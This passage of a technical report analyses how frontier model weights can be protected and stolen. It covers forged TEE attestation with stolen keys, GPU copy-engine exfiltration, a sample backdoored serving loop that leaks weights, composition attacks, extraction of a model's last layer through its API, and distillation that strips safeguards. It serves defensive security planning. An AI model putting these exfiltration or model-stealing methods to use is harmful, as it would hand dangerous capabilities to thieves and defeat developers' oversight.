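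The same method would probably reveal much less about the weights directly. To recognize a weight, an attacker would need to see a known value encrypted at the same address, and the attacker couldn't guess the values of most blocks of weights. Stealing an attestation key is a much easier way to get the weights.

### What a stolen attestation key opens

With the stolen key, an attacker can sign a false report that an ordinary program is running in a fully updated TEE. The attacker sends the report to a key broker with their own public key. The signature is valid and the measurement matches the approved one, so the broker sends the attacker the decryption key for the weights. The attacker then decrypts the weights on an unprotected computer.

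The broker's other precautions (the fresh challenge, the list of approved measurements and the temporary public key) all depend on the attestation key being secret, so they don't help much if it is stolen. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature looks the same whether the hardware or a thief made it, and that OPAQUE does not claim to have solved this problem.

The attack also undermines GPU attestation, although nobody in these experiments extracted a key from a GPU. Chuang and colleagues took a genuine attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in another computer and presented it as their own, with a forged processor report to make the combination convincing. They then ran a chat interface for a language model that passed NVIDIA's attestation check despite having no TEE protection. A GPU's attestation shows that a genuine GPU exists, but the owner relies on the processor's attestation to know that this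 GPU is attached to the right machine.

Suppose a developer sends encrypted weights to 100 customers and the broker accepts any genuine, updated Intel server. A thief needs the encrypted file and one attestation key. The key can come from any such server, including one bought second-hand, so the developer is relying on the physical security of machines it has never seen.

An owner can reduce this risk by accepting only particular chips in known, guarded buildings, which would make a key stolen from any other chip useless. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects have begun to do this. AMD's normal attestation report identifies the chip, but some cloud companies use an alternative signing key that leaves this information out, so the owner would have to insist on the normal report. A list of approved chips also does not protect against an insider who can reach a listed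 machine.

### Who is responsible for physical access?

Intel and AMD both say these attacks are outside their threat models, the sets of attacks they designed their TEEs to resist. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), AMD announced that it planned no fix for Battering RAM, and it said the same about TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). In its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel keeps its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope.

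TEE vendors' published documents had always excluded invasive physical attacks, but many buyers expected protection against them. The security writer Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly what TEEs are supposed to protect against. As Asad and colleagues explain, the exclusion means that a cloud customer who doesn't trust the company to run the hypervisor must still trust it with custody of the hardware.

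A TEE is still a real improvement in a well-guarded data center. An attacker has to get a device onto the right server's motherboard, where guards, cameras or a second technician might detect it, whereas without a TEE an administrator could copy the weights from a desk. KU Leuven mentions maintenance staff and government surveillance as ways to get that physical access, so the remaining risk comes mostly from insiders and states.

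A TEE helps much less on a customer's own premises, where the customer already has root and can open the machine in private. It would stop a customer who tries only software attacks, but not one who is prepared to spend $1,000 and learn how to attack the hardware. The Weight Custody Manifest targets this setting, so an owner should treat it as a way to enforce a contract against mostly honest customers.

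For the most dangerous models, which call for SL4 or SL5, RAND requires a TEE that includes protection against physical attacks, Pattern Labs and Anthropic report. Intel's and AMD's current products do not offer that protection, so an owner would have to add it with tamper-resistant enclosures, guards and control over who repairs the machines.

### Attacks that need no physical access

A TEE replaces trust in a large operating system with trust in a chip and its firmware, which also have flaws. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone to extract the secret behind AMD's attestation keys from a Milan processor, part of the first generation with SEV-SNP.

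AMD had designed the keys so that breaking old firmware would not endanger new firmware. Each chip contains a root secret, and a chain of hashes produces one value for each firmware version:

- value(255) = root secret
- value(*i* − 1) = hash(value(*i*))

Firmware with version 10 receives value(10). It can hash value(10) to get value(9), but it can't calculate value(11) because reversing the hash is impractical. An attacker who controls version 10 therefore can't sign as version 11. AMD's real scheme repeats this for several layers of firmware.

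The scheme fails if someone obtains the root secret, as Shen and Qin did. They first ran their own code on the AMd Secure Processor through a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021, which is in code permanently built into the chip. They then found that AMD had blocked reading the fuses that store the secret but had not properly blocked writing to them, and they used this to recover the secret. With it, they could forge reports for any firmware version. They assume an attacker who has root access to the host and can change its firmware, as the staff of an untrusted cloud company could.

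AMD replied that the second step needed no action because it depends on the flaw AMD had already disclosed. But a verifier still can't tell a forged report from a real one. AMD certifies each processor family separately, so an owner can refuse all Milan chips, and anyone who releases keys to valuable weights probably should.

A malicious host can also learn about a guest by watching how it uses shared parts of the processor. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research in which a cloud host inferred sensitive data from TDX guests through cache behavior and timing. Intel says programmers can prevent this by ensuring that memory accesses do not depend on secrets. Ordinary matrix multiplication reads the weights in the same order whatever their values, so such attacks seem more dangerous for users' data and encryption keys than for the weights.

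### The signatures underneath

All of these procedures rely on digital signatures. AMD signs its reports with ECDSA, a method based on elliptic curves, and the NIST example uses RSA to deliver the decryption key for the weights. Anyone who could forge the signatures mathematically could impersonate any TEE without tampering with the hardware or exploiting a firmware flaw.

A large enough quantum computer could do this by running Shor's algorithm, which would break both ECDSA and RSA. The newer US post-quantum standards are designed to resist such computers. An owner designing a key-release system has good reason to ask the chipmakers when attestation will use those standards, and to make sure the key broker can change algorithms without a redesign.

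## Can the accelerator itself control who reads the weights?

Intel's, AMD's and IBM's TEEs protect host memory, but a large model's weights are in an accelerator's HBM most of the time. NVIDIA's recent data-center GPUs protect that memory too. They stop the host from reading it and encrypt data entering or leaving the GPU, often slowing the server by only a few percent. An owner aiming at SL5 would still have two problems. The GPU's protection depends on the processor's TEE, and the weights are probably unencrypted once they reach HBM.

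### Native support and attachment

An accelerator with native support has its own hardware for isolating memory, encrypting traffic and proving its identity. It receives encrypted weights, decrypts them internally and encrypts the results before they leave. An accelerator without this hardware can only be attached to a processor's TEE, which controls it from outside. The blogger elsiejang1 notes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer native support and treat attachment as a fallback that is not fully secure and may leak information through side channels.

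NVIDIA's GPUs have built-in protection but can't use it on their own. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examines the H100, a Hopper-generation GPU whose protection works only with a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. The virtual machine holds the model before it is loaded onto the GPU and has full authority to configure the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine can defeat the GPU's protection too.

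*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes two ways to move data between the processor and the GPU. In the older one, the guest encrypts data and puts it in a shared "bounce buffer", and the GPU fetches and decrypts it. In the newer one, the GPU accesses the guest's private memory directly while hardware encrypts the link, using two standards called TDISP and IDE. This needs a compatible processor and a GPU from the Blackwell generation, Hopper's successor. The newer method saves a copying step, but it doesn't give a protected area to an accelerator that lacks one.

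### Starting a GPU in confidential mode

On an H100, the process runs roughly like this:

1. An administrator selects confidential mode. The setting takes effect when the GPU next resets.
2. A small security processor on the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on the rest of the firmware before running it.
3. The GPU blocks the host from its protected memory and from most of its control registers.
4. The guest's driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive 44 session keys from it. Different engines have different keys, and most have separate keys for each direction of travel.
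5. The guest checks the GPU's signed attestation report, then marks the GPU as ready to run programs.
6. When the guest shuts down, the GPU deletes the keys and wipes its memory before anyone else can use it.

Software in the guest sets the ready mark, so the GPU can't force the owner to check the report properly. The owner has to include that check in the guest's measured software. A third setting, meant for developers, switches the GPU's performance counters back on, which could reveal what a program is doing. With this setting, the GPU is already marked as ready when it starts, which NVIDIA (2025) lists as a known issue in its August 2025 release notes. Attestation would reveal the setting, but a guest that skipped attestation could load weights without detecting it.

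### What the GPU checks on each access

In confidential mode, most of the GPU's memory belongs to a compute protected region, which holds the weights. The GPU's processing units can work on data there at full speed. According to Gu and colleagues, once a compute engine has used the region, the GPU blocks it from all memory outside. The rule is approximately this:

```
check(compute_engine, address):
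    if address is in the protected region:
        mark compute_engine as protected
        allow
    if compute_engine is not marked as protected:
        allow
    otherwise:
        raise a memory fault
```

NVIDIA adapted the idea from a feature that stops people from copying films. Any engine that had read a film's decrypted frames could then write only inside the protected area, except the engine that sends the picture to the display.

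This rule is the closest thing on an NVIDIA GPU to the mainframe's check on every reference, but it limits where an engine can put data after reading protected memory, whereas a storage key determines which programs can read a block. On a mainframe, an inference program under key 7 can copy weights into a block that any program can read. GPU code that tried to copy them into unprotected memory would cause a fault.

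The GPU's rule is also much coarser than storage keys, because it divides memory into only two classes, protected and unprotected, instead of 16. The weights, the users' data and the results are all in the protected region, so the rule does not stop one part of the inference program from reading another part's data.

Copy engines encrypt data as they move it out of the region, and the guest has the keys to decrypt it. An intruder inside the guest can therefore use a copy engine to export the weights and then decrypt them, and the hardware would treat this as an ordinary transfer.

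### How well the GPU shuts out the host

Gu and colleagues tested the block on control registers by reading all 4.2 million register addresses in the 16-megabyte range that the host can see. In ordinary mode, 7.94 percent returned a value. In confidential mode, only about 0.02 percent (1,042 registers) did, and nearly all the others returned zero. The researchers could not tell what most of the 1,042 registers do, because NVIDIA doesn't document them publicly.

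AES-GCM encrypts data crossing PCIe, the link between the processor and the GPU, and detects any changes to it. A counter makes the same data encrypt differently in each message. An attacker probing this link therefore could not build the kind of dictionary that Chuang and colleagues built from encrypted host memory.

Some information about the traffic is still visible. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command that the driver sends to the GPU's control processor. The driver encrypts the contents of these commands but leaves most of their metadata readable. A malicious host could follow the GPU's activity, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands. The researchers also found that the timing of larger transfers could reveal their size.

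None of these leaks exposed weights. But serving software usually loads weights through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, and much of CUDA is closed-source. Gu and colleagues left open whether that path is secure. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

GPUs that share a large model also exchange data over NVLink. Hopper has a mode that puts eight GPUs in one guest virtual machine, but that mode doesn't encrypt NVLink traffic. The GPUs mostly exchange intermediate results while serving a model, so someone who tapped NVLink would learn more about users' requests than about the weights.

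Blackwell adds NVLink encryption, but software support arrived later than the hardware. In August 2025, NVIDIA still allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential guest, too few for the largest models. A user later reported working systems with eight Blackwell B200 data-center GPUs on a newer driver, in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*

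### Does NVIDIA encrypt HBM?

The answer depends on the model of GPU, and the evidence is much better for Hopper than for its successors.

| GPU | Where its memory is | Best evidence | Is the memory encrypted? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 and H200 (Hopper) | In the chip's package | Gu and colleagues describe unencrypted data in GPU memory; elsiejang1 lists access control in place of runtime encryption as a limitation | No |
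| B200 (Blackwell) | In the chip's package | NVIDIA's release notes mention no memory encryption for it, though they do for another Blackwell GPU | Probably not |
| RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | Outside the chip | NVIDIA's release notes state that the GPU encrypts this traffic | Yes |
| Rubin | In the chip's package | NVIDIA's descriptions cover data in use and the links, without mentioning HBM encryption | Unknown |

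One source seems to contradict the entry for the B200. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that confidential mode keeps weights encrypted in GPU memory. But they measured speed and did not test security, and they list PCIe copies, the command channel and NVLink as encrypted, but not HBM. I give more weight to NVIDIA's release notes, which mention memory encryption for one Blackwell GPU and not for the other, though an omission is weak evidence.

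NVIDIA promises to secure data "at rest, in transit, and in use" on Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, which could mean encryption or access control. VentureBeat reports that a Rubin rack "encrypts every bus" across its 72 GPUs and 36 processors. A bus is a connection, so neither statement establishes whether the contents of HBM are encrypted.

NVIDIA has a reasonable case for treating HBM differently from other memory. The attacks with cheap interposers worked because the processor's memory modules plug into sockets. HBM is in the same package as the GPU, so an attacker would have to open the package to reach the wiring. Gu and colleagues say this is likely to destroy the chip.

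Speed probably matters too, because encryption hardware for HBM would have to keep up with the memory. Rubin's HBM can deliver up to 22 terabytes per second, about 86 times the capacity of the GPU's PCIe link.

### Closer to a storage key than to a cipher

Hopper therefore protects weights in HBM much as a mainframe protects a fetch-protected block. In both cases, the data is unencrypted in memory, and hardware controls who can read it.

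As on a mainframe, anyone who gets around the check gets usable data. On an H100, a flaw in the firewall would expose the weights, as would a laboratory that could probe HBM without destroying it.

Erasing the weights also takes more work on the H100. A system with encrypted memory can make the data unreadable by deleting the key, but the H100 has to overwrite the memory, and a mistake in that step could leave weights behind for the next user.

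The rule has the advantage of being harder to change than a storage key. On z/OS, the operating system and authorized programs can set a block's key at any time. On an H100, the GPU's own hardware and signed firmware set up the protected region, and the host cannot switch off confidential mode without a reset that wipes the memory. The owner has to trust NVIDIA's firmware for this, but not the host's kernel.

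### What confidential mode costs

Published figures for the loss of speed range from almost nothing to more than 60 percent. Most of the difference seems to come from the serving software and the type of work.

| Hardware | Model | Software and workload | Speed lost | Measured by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One H200 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Triton with TensorRT-LLM, batches of 1 to 64 | 62.8%, falling to 35.0% | Schambach and colleagues |
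| One B200 | Qwen3, 8 billion | Standard SGLang, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34 to 39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200 | Nemotron 3 Super, 120 billion | SGLang without overlapping steps, 16 to 64 requests | 1.7 to 2.8% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200 | Qwen2.5, 72 billion | Modified SGLang, 1 to 32 requests | Nothing measurable | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | Modified SGLang, 32 requests with long answers | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
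| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | Modified SGLang, 32 requests with long answers | 2.8 to 3.6% | Asad and Grunseid |

The H200 result comes from *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026). *ENCLAVEX* describes its own system's overhead as negligible compared with a server already in confidential mode. The figures in the table compare confidential mode with an ordinary server, which is the comparison an owner needs.

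Asad and Grunseid give the clearest explanation of where the time goes. They ran each test twice on the same machine and changed only the confidential settings. The GPU's arithmetic was hardly any slower. The delay came from communication, because every command from the host to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode:

added time per step ≈ number of commands per step × 12 microseconds

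They checked this on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model in the serving program vLLM. One step, which produced a token for each of eight requests, took 4.51 milliseconds on the ordinary server and 6.79 milliseconds in confidential mode, so the server produced a third fewer tokens per second. The software sent about 185 commands per step, which accounts for almost all of the extra 2.28 milliseconds.

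The formula also explains why results for small and large models can differ so much. A step takes longer on a large model, so a fixed delay is a smaller share of that time. Larger batches have a similar effect, which fits the decline that Schambach and colleagues measured on the H200.

Server software can avoid much of the delay by bundling commands. In a test program with 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long. When the researchers recorded the whole step so that the host could start it with a single command, the step took only 4 percent longer.

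The standard version of SGLang lost speed for another reason. It normally copies finished tokens back to the host while the GPU works on the next step, but confidential mode made the GPU wait for each copy. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread, which removed nearly all of the loss. An operator who tests confidential mode with unmodified software could easily mistake this slowdown for a hardware limit.

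The slowdown from encrypting NVLink traffic is harder to avoid. Encryption reduced the bandwidth between GPUs by 10 to 18 percent. The GPUs exchange most data while they process a user's prompt, so the performance loss depends on how much of the work is prompt processing. With MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, the loss was 14.4 percent for answers of 256 tokens but only 1.1 percent for answers of 2,048 tokens. Single runs could be off by about two percentage points. Training in a standard number format took 11 to 13 percent longer because the GPUs exchange data throughout. Reports of a 10 or 15 percent loss and reports of a 2 percent loss can therefore both be correct if they measured different workloads.

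NVIDIA also reports minimal overhead for Qwen 3.5 on SGLang, and *Confidential AI Solutions* promises that a whole Rubin rack will perform almost as well as an unencrypted one. NVIDIA sells the hardware, so the independent tests are more useful for an owner's planning.

Confidential mode slows down loading the weights much more than serving. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers from host to GPU at 3.5 to 10 gigabytes per second in confidential mode, compared with about 52 without it. At those speeds, the 217 gigabytes that each GPU held in the *FlashBoot* example would take 22 to 62 seconds to load instead of about 4. This hardly matters for a server that runs for weeks, but it would matter for one that often switches models or keeps part of the weights in host memory.

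Confidential mode also disables some features. GPUs can't exchange data directly with network cards, which makes it harder to spread one model's work over several machines. Detailed profiling is off because the measurements could leak secrets. NVIDIA's August 2025 release also did not support the Multi-Process Service, a risky way of sharing a GPU.

### What SL5 would require of an accelerator

Speed is therefore not a strong argument against confidential mode on a well-tuned server. It is harder to tell whether the protection is strong enough. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues sets requirements for accelerators that handle protected weights and finds that current products fall short.

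| Requirement in the SL5 draft | Blackwell |
| --- | --- |
| The accelerator controls who can access its memory, and even a privileged host can't override it | Depends on the processor's TEE |
| The accelerator checks signatures on all the code it runs, including individual operations | Checks its own firmware; code verification otherwise depends on the processor's TEE |
| Hardware encrypts all traffic between accelerators | Yes |
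| Tamper protection covers every place where data is unencrypted | NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks |
| Something prevents permitted operations from being combined to leak data | No such mechanism |

The draft also requires each accelerator to have an identity key from the factory and a protected store for its other keys. Before exchanging data, accelerators must be able to verify one another's identities without relying on the host.

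The most important requirement is that the accelerator control its own memory. On current NVIDIA GPUs, the guest's driver holds the session keys, so an attacker who breaks out of the serving program and takes over the guest's kernel can have a copy engine send out the weights and then decrypt them. The GPU's firewall doesn't prevent this because it blocks the host but permits the guest. A physical attack that exposes the guest's memory could also let an attacker steal the session keys.

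An accelerator that met the draft's requirement would deal directly with the owner of the weights. The process could look like this:

1. The owner checks the accelerator's attestation and encrypts the weights so that only that accelerator can decrypt them.
2. The host copies the encrypted weights into the accelerator's memory.
3. The accelerator removes the host's access to that memory before it decrypts anything.
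4. It runs only code that carries an approved signature.
5. It encrypts the output and only then lets the host read it.

An attacker who controlled the host or the guest would see only encrypted weights, but could still switch the machine off or refuse to pass on requests.

The tamper requirement would also change what owners need from HBM. NVIDIA relies on the difficulty of opening the package, while Thiergart and colleagues want protection wherever data is unencrypted. That includes the GPU's processing units, which memory encryption cannot protect because they must work on unencrypted values. The draft does not specify a method but suggests that a chip could erase its secrets when it detects tampering. An operation with a billion dollars can afford to ruin many chips while learning to open one without damaging it, so the stricter requirement seems reasonable for SL5.

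### Removing the processor from the trusted computing base

Thiergart and colleagues cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Ascend accelerators, as evidence that an accelerator can do without a processor TEE. The accelerator isolates its own memory, so the processor is not part of the trusted computing base. Its firmware also checks that operations run in an approved order, which stops a host from combining them in ways the owner never approved, even if each one is harmless by itself.

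This would protect an owner of weights from several of the failures described earlier. A stolen Intel attestation key would no longer be enough to obtain the weights, because the owner would check the accelerator's identity instead. A flaw in the guest's kernel would not expose them either. The owner would depend more on the accelerator's firmware and its maker, because no other component would protect the weights from a firmware flaw.

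It is still a research design, and independent researchers have had trouble getting such ideas into commercial chips. Gu and colleagues describe Graviton, a 2018 proposal to change how a GPU handles commands. Its designers could evaluate it only through emulation because they could not modify an NVIDIA GPU. Another system, Honeycomb, avoided new hardware by analysing GPU programs before they ran instead of checking each memory access, but it works only for programs that the analysis can handle.

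AI developers therefore need chipmakers to build these features. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that new security hardware takes years to develop. They list whether suitable accelerators will be available by then as an open question. Developers have to ask for the features while the chipmaker is still designing the chip.

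### TPUs, Trainium and AMD's GPUs

Several leading developers also use accelerators from companies other than NVIDIA. In late 2025 Anthropic was using Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips as well as NVIDIA GPUs, and OpenAI had announced deals with AMD and Broadcom. elsiejang1 surveyed the public documentation and found native confidential computing only on NVIDIA's GPUs.

| Accelerator | What it offers | What the survey found missing |
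| --- | --- | --- |
| Google TPU | Secure start-up and a hardware root of trust on the seventh generation; protected virtual machines on the processor | Confidential computing on the TPU itself |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | Isolation through the Nitro System; software checks before the weights are decrypted | Memory encryption on the accelerator |
| AMD Instinct | An encrypted, authenticated connection to an SEV-SNP guest | A protected area on the GPU itself |

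At a workshop in October 2025, a Google representative confirmed the position on TPUs and said that more demand might change Google's plans. Google DeepMind had already listed TPUs with confidential computing as part of its highest security level in May 2024. The survey is about a year old, so chipmakers may have added features since.

Missing memory encryption is a weaker criticism than it may seem, because the H100 does not encrypt its HBM either. It matters more that an H100 can block its own host, while an accelerator that is only attached to a processor's TEE relies on the processor to keep others out. Amazon's approach may still be good enough for an owner who trusts Amazon to run the machines, but not for one who wants the chip itself to stop Amazon from reading the weights.

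A developer that serves one model on several kinds of chip has to protect the weights on all of them, because a thief would target the least protected. Using NVIDIA's confidential mode on half the servers does little to prevent theft if the other half hold the same weights without comparable protection. The developer could keep its most sensitive models on the better-protected chips, but it would then lose some of the flexibility it wanted from buying different chips.

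### What storage keys would add to a GPU

If a chipmaker went further and gave each 4-kilobyte block of accelerator memory its own 7-bit storage key, the keys would take up little space. A terabyte of weights would need 214 megabytes of keys. A single Rubin GPU has up to 288 gigabytes of HBM, or about 70 million blocks, so its keys would take up about 62 megabytes. By comparison, confidential mode already reserves 700 megabytes on a B200.

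Larger blocks would need even less space for keys. Weights occupy long, continuous ranges of memory, and the GPUs in the CloakLM tests used pages of 2 megabytes. With blocks of that size, the keys for a Rubin GPU would take up about 120 kilobytes and could probably stay on the chip.

Reading the keys would not take much bandwidth either. If a Rubin GPU read its memory at 22 terabytes per second and fetched one key for each 4-kilobyte block, the keys would add about 4.7 gigabytes per second, or 0.02 percent. In practice, GPUs read memory in much smaller pieces, so the chip would need to cache recently used keys, as it does address translations. Designers would have to be careful if several customers shared that cache, because Zhang and colleagues built a covert channel using a shared cache of address translations.

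The keys would be most useful on the copy engines. At present, a copy engine will export anything in the protected region to a guest that has the session keys. A chipmaker could instead attach a key to each copy command, as IBM does with channel programs:

- The weights are in fetch-protected blocks with key 1.
- The code that multiplies by the weights runs under key 1.
- That code writes its results into other blocks with key 1, which have no fetch protection.
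- All copy commands run under key 2 once the weights are loaded.

An intruder in the guest could then still collect results, but a command to copy out the weights would fault. This would improve on the present division into protected and unprotected memory. It would work only if the intruder could not run other code under key 1 and the approved code never copied weights into the blocks without fetch protection, which a copy command under any key can read.

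The protection then depends on who sets the keys. If the guest's driver sets them, an attacker who controls the guest's kernel can give the copy command key 1, and the GPU is no safer than before. Mainframe storage keys rely on the operating system in the same way.

The GPU's firmware would be a better choice. It could assign key 1 as it decrypts the weights, accept only code the owner has signed for that key, and block any change until a reset has wiped the memory. The attestation report could include these settings, so the owner could check them before releasing the weights. Neither the host nor the guest could then give itself access.

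But the firmware would take over the role that z/OS has on a mainframe, since it would set the keys and could read everything. An owner would want it to be small, stable and open to inspection. NVIDIA's firmware is closed, and Gu and colleagues had to infer much of what it does from the outside. NVIDIA also ships the control processor's firmware with its driver releases, so the code that sets the keys could change with each release.

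## What can leak through a program that is allowed to read the weights?

Even if an accelerator's firmware assigned storage keys correctly, the inference program would still need the key to the weights. Once the program had read them, the hardware would check which blocks it wrote to, but not whether the data came from the weights. The program could therefore copy weights into a log, a file or a reply to a user without failing a check.

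### Who may read, and where the data may go

Access control determines who may read data, and information-flow control determines where the data may go afterwards. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues reproduces NIST's explanation of this distinction, in which flow control covers "where information can travel within a system and between systems".

Storage keys are access control. Suppose that the weights are in fetch-protected blocks with key 7, and someone has altered the inference program so that it works like this:

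```
serve(request):                       # runs under key 7
    answer = run_model(weights, request)
    send(answer + next_1000_bytes(weights))
```

Every read passes the key check. At 10,000 requests per second, this program would send out a terabyte of weights in about 28 hours. A TEE would not stop it either if the owner had approved that version.

Under a strict flow rule, the system would label the weights, copy the label to anything a program computes from them, and block all labeled data from leaving. This would stop the program from leaking the weights, but it would also block every answer, because answers are computed from the weights. The owner has to make an exception for answers, and an attacker can try to get the weights out through it. NVIDIA's protected region has a similar gap, since its copy engines can export what the other engines must keep inside.

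### Approving the code

Hardware can't make a program use the weights only for inference, so people have to check the code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic try to make this easier by keeping the program inside the TEE small and general. It loads and runs whatever model it receives, so one program can serve many models and may rarely need to change. They also advise starting from an empty container image and adding only the necessary libraries, because a flaw in any library could expose the weights.

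A compiled program may differ from its source code, so reading the source is not enough to rule out a leak. An attacker who controls the build environment can add a hidden function to the finished program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk showing that the build tools for one type of TEE were downloaded from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so anyone with enough access to the network could have replaced them.

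The safest remedy is a reproducible build, in which the model owner and the service provider each build the program from the same source and compare the results. Every step has to be reproducible, from compiling the code to packaging the final image. Where that isn't possible, specialists can use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source, but this takes more judgment than checking whether two files are identical.

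Developers can then sign the approved program, which ties their approval to those exact bytes. The SL5 draft's Weight Enclaves run only signed code. In a May 2025 report, Anthropic wrote that it required signed code changes in repositories containing model weights and security infrastructure. It also required extra reviews for some changes and used its model Claude to help review routine ones.

A signature shows who approved the code, but the approver may not have noticed everything it does. Reviewing code with a model saves time, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may write code specifically to mislead AI reviewers. Changes that can affect how a program handles weights probably still need a human reviewer.

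### When harmless operations add up

Code can leak weights even when every operation is signed and correct. In a composition attack, an attacker combines permitted operations in an order that exports data.

Suppose an accelerator accepts two signed operations from its host. One multiplies a table of weights *W* by a list of numbers *x*, and the other exports the result. Inference needs both. But a compromised host can choose an *x* that is all zeros except for a single 1, and the result is then one column of *W*. For example, if *W* has the rows (2, 5) and (7, 1), then *x* = (1, 0) gives (2, 7) and *x* = (0, 1) gives (5, 1), so the host has the whole table after two multiplications. A table with 10,000 columns would take 10,000 permitted multiplications.

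An ordinary user can't do this, because the user supplies text and the model computes *x* from it. The attacker must control the order of the operations and their inputs, as the host usually does.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest two defenses: enforcing an approved order of operations, as Ascend-CC's firmware does, and restricting the accelerator to **fused kernels**. A kernel here is a program that runs on an accelerator, not the core of an operating system. A fused kernel combines several operations into one program, so the host can't insert its own *x* halfway through or collect an intermediate result. In the example, the host could only submit a user's text and receive the next piece of the answer.

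The developer has to check each fused kernel as a unit and in combination with the other permitted kernels. This approach doesn't require a chipmaker's cooperation, but it complicates the software. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether either defense is practical for training, fine-tuning and interpretability research. Interpretability is probably the hardest case, because researchers study the intermediate results that a fused kernel hides.

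### Recovering weights from answers

Users with no control over the host have also recovered weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues extracted the last layer of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, through the public interface for under $20.

A language model ends each step by multiplying a table of weights by an internal list of *d* numbers:

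scores = *W* × *h*

The result is one score for each token in the model's vocabulary, about 50,000 for these models. But all those scores come from only *d* numbers, so they can vary in only *d* independent ways. The attack used this fact as follows:

1. The researchers collected more than *d* complete sets of scores. The interface showed only the highest few, but it also let users raise the scores of chosen tokens, so the researchers could bring each token into view.
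2. They calculated how many of the sets were independent of one another. This number is *d*, and it was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage.
3. The same calculation gave them *W*, except for an unknown change of coordinates that doesn't affect which scores the layer can produce.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them about the attack. A fused kernel that still exported the scores would not have prevented it, so an owner has to decide exactly what an answer may contain. Returning text without scores makes the attack much harder.

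The result showed that a model's answers can reveal exact information about its weights, but Babbage's last layer has only about 100 million weights. The method can't recover the earlier layers because it can't undo the nonlinear steps between them and the output, so it is not a practical way to steal a whole leading model.

### Imitating a model without copying it

By 2026, AI developers were reporting a different kind of extraction on a much larger scale. In **distillation**, a developer collects answers from a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to imitate them. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000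 fraudulent accounts. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had harvested its models' answers too.

The numbers then grew quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, including these five:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
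| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Anthropic made these attributions itself, and it competes with the companies it names. It can count the exchanges from its own records, but it can't as easily tell how much the student models improved. Anthropic says that Alibaba used the answers to train three versions of its Qwen model. It also says that in Anthropic's own research, fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected produced significant gains.

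Distillation does not copy weights. If an average answer in Alibaba's campaign took up 8 kilobytes, the company received about 1.2 terabytes of text, more than a trillion weights take up at one byte each. Yet this text need not have contained a single weight. The difference matters to both sides:

- A thief with the weights has the original model and everything it can do. A student learns only what the collected answers teach it, and it may be worse at the rest.
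- A thief can run the model at once. A distiller first has to train a student, although at a fraction of the cost of developing the same abilities independently.
- The thief has to break into a protected system. A distiller needs accounts, and must keep them working long enough to collect the answers.

Safeguards can be lost through distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, as well as through theft. Anthropic reports that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a student trained without permission. It also found that a student can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even if the answers contain little about those subjects, because the student picks up the teacher's general reasoning.

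Memory protection doesn't prevent distillation, because the distiller receives only answers that the service meant to send. The useful defenses control who can use the model and how much. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts on its Mythos models, which the public can't use. Zhipu tried to collect cybersecurity answers from the publicly available Fable but gave up after Fable's safeguards degraded the answers. It then switched to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and another company's leading model, whose safeguards it considered weaker.

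### Limiting how fast data can leave

The owner can also limit outgoing data. Weights are much larger than answers, so a limit can let the answers through while making theft very slow. This works against any attacker who has to use the network, including one who has taken over the inference program and the kernel.

The calculation is simple:

time = number of weights × bytes per weight ÷ (limit per outlet × number of outlets)

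Sending out one terabyte takes about 11.6 days at one megabyte per second, and about 3.2 years at ten kilobytes per second. An attacker can shorten these times by making the weights smaller or by using more output channels.

Ordinary file compression saves relatively little space, because trained weights look almost random. Rounding them saves much more. Storing each weight in two bits instead of eight shrinks the terabyte to 250 gigabytes. This would damage the model, perhaps badly, but the attacker might accept a worse model or repair some of the damage with further training.

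| Limit per outlet | One terabyte, one outlet | Rounded to 250 GB, one outlet | Rounded to 250 GB, ten outlets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
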